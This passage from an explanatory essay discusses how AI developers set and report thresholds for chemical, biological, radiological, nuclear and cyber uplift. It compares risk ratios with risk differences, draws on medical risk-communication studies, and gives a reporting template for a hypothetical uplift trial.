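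### The Threshold Exceedance framework

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) combines a difference with fixed levels. The framework comes from Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a test of a pre-release model, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans with or without AI, and experts rated the plans without knowing which ones were written with AI.

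The framework defines material uplift as a "relative increase" in capability over other public tools, but its threshold is a difference. The average rating must rise by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure, and the rise must also pass a statistical test. Ten percent is ten percentage points for an estimated likelihood of success, or one point on an 11-point scale. The increase must appear both when people write a plan with AI from the start and when they use AI to revise a plan they wrote alone.

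The framework also sets fixed levels for the plans written with AI. At least 10% must involve expert-level instruction from the model, and more than 70% must involve practical scientific instruction. All four weapon types passed both tests easily. A final test compares the experts' estimates of success with how often past plots succeeded. It uses the lower of the averages from the technical and operational experts:

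| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Material uplift | no | no | yes | no |
| Estimated chance of delivery | 11% | 7% | 23% | 8% |
| Level required | 55% | 26% | 7% | 17% |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | not assessed |
| Level required | 3% | 4% | 2% | not assessed |

A model crosses the overall threshold only if it meets every criterion, and this model did so only for radiological weapons. After the developers added safety training and updated the content filter, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests.

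Requiring both a difference and a level prevents some false alarms, because a high success rate doesn't count unless AI contributed to it, and a gain doesn't count if the plans remain very unlikely to work. But the ten-point minimum is hard to meet when success is rare. If AI raised the estimated chance of mass casualties in a biological attack from 0.5% to 5%, the chance would pass the 4% level, but the 4.5-point rise would be less than half the minimum. A large enough improvement in another measure, such as the accuracy of the plans, could still meet the uplift criterion.

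Because the framework takes its levels from past plots, it allows a higher chance of success for weapons with which attackers have succeeded more often. The required chance of delivery is highest for chemical weapons because 214 of 387 recorded chemical plots led to the use of an agent, compared with only three of 42 radiological plots. The radiological plans' 23% would have fallen short of the level for chemical or biological weapons. Past success rates help describe the baseline, but they don't show how much success is acceptable.

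### Wording that leaves the scale open

Most company thresholds are less specific. The Frontier Model Forum found that, as of May 2025, its members' frameworks shared one main biological threshold. A model meets it if it significantly enables people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, "compared to other available resources".

This wording specifies what to compare AI with, but not how to express the result. If success rises from 0.1% to 1%, one company could call the tenfold increase significant while another, following the same rule, could call the 0.9-percentage-point increase insignificant. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "significant" has no agreed definition and that developers have to use their judgment.

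The wording of some members' thresholds suggests a fixed level. Amazon's threshold refers to non-experts who can "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta's refers to people who can "consistently" carry out complex laboratory work. Amazon also requires material uplift over public tools, so its threshold combines a level with a comparison.

The same disagreement exists for cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare Google DeepMind's threshold with OpenAI's "High" threshold. Google DeepMind's concerns additional expected harm at severe scale. OpenAI's concerns what a model can do, such as automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and doesn't mention what attackers could do without the model. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

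Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for misuse based on added expected harm. They multiply that harm by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access and potentially higher when anyone can download and modify the model. A threshold based only on success rates would treat all these releases alike. Anterola and colleagues think the approach is workable for cyberattacks, though their figures are illustrative. They found too little evidence to set a number for biological risks.

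### A combined rule

Suppose that 500 people a year attempt an attack that does $20 million of damage when it succeeds, and that a company will accept at most $50 million a year in added harm from a new model. This limit allows 2.5 extra successes a year, or a risk difference of 0.5 percentage points. If the model raises the success rate by more than that, the company must strengthen its safeguards.

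The company adds two other triggers. A ratio of at least 5 leads to further testing, as long as success with the model is at least 0.1%, which prevents alarms over negligible probabilities. A total success rate of 2%, or ten successful attacks a year, leads the company to alert the government and other developers. Three models then arrive in turn:

| | Success with existing tools | Success with the new model | Ratio | Difference | Response |
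| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.02% | 0.2% | 10 | 0.18 points | further testing |
| Model B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 4 | 0.6 points | stronger safeguards |
| Model C | 1.7% | 2.1% | 1.2 | 0.4 points | alert to others |

Model A adds only $18 million of expected harm a year, but its tenfold effect is an early warning. Model B has a smaller ratio and adds $60 million, which is over the limit. If restricting access halved Model B's exposure factor, its added harm would fall to $30 million and the company could release it.

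By the time Model C arrives, other developers' models have raised the success rate with existing tools to 1.7%. Model C adds $40 million, which is within the limit, but attackers using it would succeed 10.5 times a year. If the company withheld it, they would still succeed 8.5 times, so most of the response has to come from outside the company, for example through better defenses for the likely targets.

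If the company acted only when a model crossed all three thresholds, following the Threshold Exceedance framework's requirement that every criterion be met, it would do nothing about any of these models, even though success would have risen from 0.02% to 2.1%, a 105-fold increase. Letting each threshold trigger its own response avoids this but produces more false alarms. When success is rare, the ratio is the threshold most likely to raise a false alarm, so the company can limit the burden by attaching a minor response to it, such as further testing.

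## Reporting a result so that readers see its size

Most people who act on an uplift trial will read only a summary, and sometimes only a headline. Reporting only a ratio or only a difference leaves out information they need. Experiments in medicine have shown that the choice between the two also changes what readers decide.

### The same result in two formats

*Measured enthusiasm* (Naylor, Chen and Strauss, 1992) tested 100 doctors at teaching hospitals in Toronto. It presented three outcomes from the Helsinki Heart Study, the drug trial described earlier, as if they came from separate trials. Half of the questionnaires, assigned at random, gave absolute differences, and the other half gave relative ones. Doctors who saw relative differences rated effectiveness about 0.6 points higher on average, on an 11-point scale. A fourth "trial", which gave the years of treatment needed to prevent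 one heart attack, got even lower ratings than the absolute differences did.

Forrow, Taylor and Arnold, in *Absolutely relative* (1992), showed each doctor the same results in absolute and relative terms. Of 235 doctors, 108 gave different answers to the two versions, and 97 of those were more inclined to treat patients after reading the relative version. The other 127 gave the same answer to both.

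A 2011 Cochrane review by Akl and colleagues covered 35 studies of how people respond to different statistical formats. People understood relative and absolute risk reductions about equally well, but they perceived the relative reductions as larger (by about 0.4 standard deviations) and found them more persuasive (by about 0.7).

Statistical training doesn't seem to prevent this. *Communicating clinical trial outcomes* notes that doctors typically study statistics but still base recommendations more on relative than on absolute reductions. Members of 13 English health authorities were also more willing to fund breast screening and cardiac rehabilitation when they saw relative figures, and the gap was wider for screening, where the outcome is rarer.

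These experiments mostly used hypothetical decisions, so they don't show how much the format changes what doctors or officials do in practice. They also don't show that the absolute figure always gives the right impression. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a randomized survey of doctors in Geneva and recently hospitalized patients. A treatment looked least useful when the survey gave absolute survival rates and most useful when it gave the relative reduction in deaths. Respondents judged the treatment most accurately when they saw absolute survival, absolute mortality and the relative reduction together.

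### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that some newer contraceptive pills carried about twice the risk of dangerous blood clots as older pills. The risk was roughly one in 7,000 women a year with the older pills and two in 7,000 with the newer ones, which is a risk ratio of 2 and a risk difference of about 0.014 percentage points.

Many women stopped taking the pill. After several years of decline, abortions in England and Wales rose by about 13,000 the next year, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues attribute the increase to the scare. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the timing fits. Pregnancy also causes blood clots. Estimates at the time put the rate at about twice that of the newer pills, so women who stopped and became pregnant increased the risk they were trying to avoid.

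The warning was accurate, but a woman who heard only that her risk had doubled couldn't tell that it was still very small. The absolute figure would have helped because the baseline was well known and applied to the women who heard the warning.

### The dispute over vaccine efficacy

The first COVID-19 vaccine trials drew the opposite complaint. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, about 0.04% of vaccinated people and 0.75% of people given a placebo developed the disease. In Moderna's, the figures were 0.07% and 1.2%. Both companies reported a relative reduction of about 95%, but the absolute reductions were only 0.7 and 1.1 percentage points.

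Brown calls the 95% figure disinformation and argues that randomized trials shouldn't report relative measures at all. The complaint is partly fair, because many people took 95% efficacy to mean that the vaccine protects 95 of every 100 people who receive it, when it means that the vaccine prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise have occurred. Brown also points out that US Food and Drug Administration guidance recommends giving the public both measures.

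But Brown then describes the vaccines as having very low efficacy, which doesn't follow. The absolute reduction could not exceed the placebo group's rate of 0.75%, which was low because the trial followed people for only a few months. In Brown's own table of hypothetical trials, the same vaccine, with a relative reduction of 95%, has an absolute reduction of 0.95 percentage points if 1% of the placebo group becomes infected and 19 points if 20% does.

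Olliaro, Torreele and Vaillant made the milder criticism in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2021 that researchers should report absolute reductions as well as relative ones. They calculated that 119 people had to receive the Pfizer vaccine to prevent one case in the trial, compared with 217 during Israel's mass vaccination. The relative reduction was about the same in both, so the difference between 119 and 217 mostly reflects different infection rates and follow-up times.

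Alonso-Coello and colleagues point out that studies with different lengths of follow-up will almost certainly have different risk differences, so authors should say what period a result covers. Their advice to apply the relative effect to each group's baseline works well for a vaccine, because exposure to the virus is a necessary step that the vaccine doesn't change, so exposure largely cancels out of the ratio.

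An uplift trial resembles the vaccine trials more than the pill warning, because its absolute result depends heavily on the trial's conditions. A rise of 0.5 percentage points in a two-day trial could be much larger among attackers who keep trying for a year. The ratio may not carry over either, for the reasons given earlier, so a report needs to give both measures and describe the trial's conditions.

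### A rule that few trials follow

In medicine, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996, is a checklist of what a trial report should contain. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) extends the checklist and includes an item stating that, for yes-or-no outcomes, "presentation of both absolute and relative effect sizes is recommended". Another item covers the summary results for each treatment, the estimated effect and its precision.

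Hall, Watson and colleagues (2026) write in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* that patients and doctors judge a treatment differently depending on the measure, and that a relative measure can exaggerate the benefit when the outcome is rare. Yet published reviews have found that only 8% to 20% of trials report both absolute and relative measures, and the absolute measure is usually the one left out.

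Reporting is worse in abstracts, which rarely give both a ratio and a difference. *Outcome measures reported in abstracts of randomized controlled trials* (Seta, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020) examined 334 trials published in five leading medical journals in 2016. Of their abstracts, 169 gave only a ratio, 92 only a difference and 58 only the raw results. Eight gave both a ratio and a difference, but none of these also gave the raw results.

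Two-thirds of the abstracts for prevention trials gave only a ratio, compared with 41% for treatment trials. Outcomes in prevention trials are often rare, so their readers were more likely to need the absolute figure.

Seta and colleagues suggest that authors prefer ratios because a single ratio seems more informative. Journals also limit the length of abstracts, but a risk difference takes only a few words.

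There is also a technical reason. Logistic regression gives an odds ratio, and Hall and colleagues note that models which estimate risk ratios or differences directly often fail to produce an answer. One solution is marginal standardization, in which researchers fit a logistic regression, use it to predict every participant's probability of success with and without the treatment, and average each set of predictions. Researchers can then report the difference between the two averages and their ratio. When outcomes are rarer than 10% and the trial has fewer than 100 people, the usual confidence intervals for this method are too narrow, so Hall and colleagues point to bootstrapping, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data.

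Authors can also mislead readers by switching measures. Alonso-Coello and colleagues call it mismatched framing when a review gives benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute terms. An AI company would do this if it announced that a model makes programmers twice as productive but raises the success rate of novice attackers by only 0.9 percentage points. If that rise is from 0.1% to 1%, the model has made attackers ten times as likely to succeed.

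### Standards for AI evaluations

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed reporting standard for the documents that AI companies publish with new models. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, companies should state, for example, which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability, how uncertain the scores are, and how people performed on the same test.

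The first version applies to benchmarks, which test the model alone. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary guidance based on interviews with people who have run them. They recommend that researchers report how they chose the task and recruited participants, what AI training participants received, which models they used and whether safeguards were on. They also recommend describing what was done to prevent cheating and, for a small trial, stating which effects it lacked the power to detect.

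The guidance doesn't specify whether to report a difference or a ratio. It lists CONSORT, which recommends reporting both, as one of several useful resources. In a made-up example elsewhere in the standard, a company lists five warning signs, including novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. A rise from 0.1% to 30% would fall just short of that threshold, at 29.9 percentage points, even though it is a 300-fold increase.

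*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines that cover uplift trials. Under these guidelines, researchers should report the effect in its original units, a standardized effect size, a 95% confidence interval and the exact p-value. They should decide in advance how large an effect must be to matter in practice, and interpret the result in light of the baseline, the cost and the scale of use. For new causal claims about AI, the p-value threshold is 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05.

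The guidelines also provide a template sentence for stating results, which covers the population and task, the kind of AI access, the estimated change with its interval, the comparison condition and the study period, and adds that wider claims need more evidence. Using it would prevent many overstatements, but "estimated change" could mean either nine percentage points or a tenfold increase. For a yes-or-no outcome, "original units" presumably means percentage points, though the guidelines don't define the term. They also recommend following CONSORT, so a researcher who follows every reference would report both the absolute and the relative change.

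The guidelines list the odds ratio as an example of a standardized effect size. It is a poor choice for a headline result because readers often mistake it for a risk ratio.

### Odds ratios read as "times more likely"

Suppose 70 of 100 people succeed without AI and 90 of 100 with it. The odds rise from 70:30 to 90:10, so the odds ratio is 3.9. A headline that AI makes success 3.9 times as likely would be wrong, because it would imply a success rate of about 270%. Success is 1.3 times as likely with AI (the risk ratio), an increase of 20 percentage points.

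Anyone who knows the baseline can convert one ratio into the other:

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

Here the formula gives 3.9/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3.9), or 1.3. Hall and colleagues warn against converting the standard error the same way, because the formula treats the control arm's success rate as if it were known exactly.

One published uplift result has already been misread this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those using AI had "significantly higher odds of writing a feasible protocol" than those with only the internet, by a factor of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The word "odds" indicates that 4.7 is an odds ratio, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost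 five times more likely".

Whether that is nearly right or badly wrong depends on the baseline, and the Institute doesn't give either group's success rate alongside the figure. An odds ratio of 4.7 is compatible with all of these results:

| Feasible protocols without AI | With AI | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points |
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 14.8 points |
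| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 | 34.0 points |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 | 32.5 points |
| 80% | 94.9% | 1.2 | 14.9 points |

"Almost five times" is a fair description of the first row but a large exaggeration in the last two. The interval is convincing evidence that AI helped, but readers would have needed the two success rates to tell whether it raised the success rate by three or four percentage points or by more than 30.

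Transformer also wrote that the Institute tested this capability in a laboratory. The participants wrote protocols, and the Institute checked a selection of protocols there to validate its scoring. The figure of 4.7 therefore doesn't measure success at the laboratory work.

### A reporting template

Suppose 200 people without security training try to complete a simulated attack on a company's computer network. Six of 100 succeed with AI and one of 100 without it. The researchers could report the result like this, using the interval methods described earlier:

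| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Design | 200 novices, assigned at random, with ten days each |
| Success | Completing every stage of the attack, as defined before the trial |
| What the AI arm could use | The model under test without safeguards, plus everything the control arm had |
| What the control arm could use | Web search without AI summaries, published manuals and standard security software, but no chatbots or expert help |
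| Successes with AI | 6 of 100, or 6% (95% interval 2.8% to 12.5%) |
| Successes without AI | 1 of 100, or 1% (0.2% to 5.4%) |
| Risk difference | 5 percentage points (−0.5 to 11.5) |
| Risk ratio | 6 (0.97 to 38) |
| Fisher's exact test | One-sided p = 0.059 |
| Assumed baseline for real attackers | 0.1% over ten days, based on expert judgment, because real networks have active defenders |
| Predicted success for real attackers with AI | 0.6% if AI makes one necessary step easier, or 5.1% if it adds a second route |

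The counts are the most important entries, because readers can calculate every other measure of the trial's result from them. They also show how little evidence supports the ratio. If one more person in the control arm had succeeded, the ratio would have been 3, and if nobody had, it would have been undefined. The difference would have been four percentage points in the first case and six in the second.

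The last two rows are assumptions and predictions, so the researchers should keep them separate from the trial's results. A reader who disagrees with the 0.1% baseline can use these rows to substitute another figure. The predicted range would be even wider if it included the statistical uncertainty in the rows above.

A short summary for the public could then read:

> In a ten-day test, 6 of 100 novices completed a simulated attack with AI, compared with 1 of 100 who had only ordinary internet resources. That is five more people per 100, or six times as many. With only seven successes in total, the test can't rule out that AI made no difference, or that it helped about 11 more people per 100. Real attacks are harder. If 1 in 1,000 attackers would succeed without AI, the test suggests that between 6 and 51 in 1,000 would succeed with it, depending on whether AI multiplies the success rate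 by six or adds five successes per 100 attackers.
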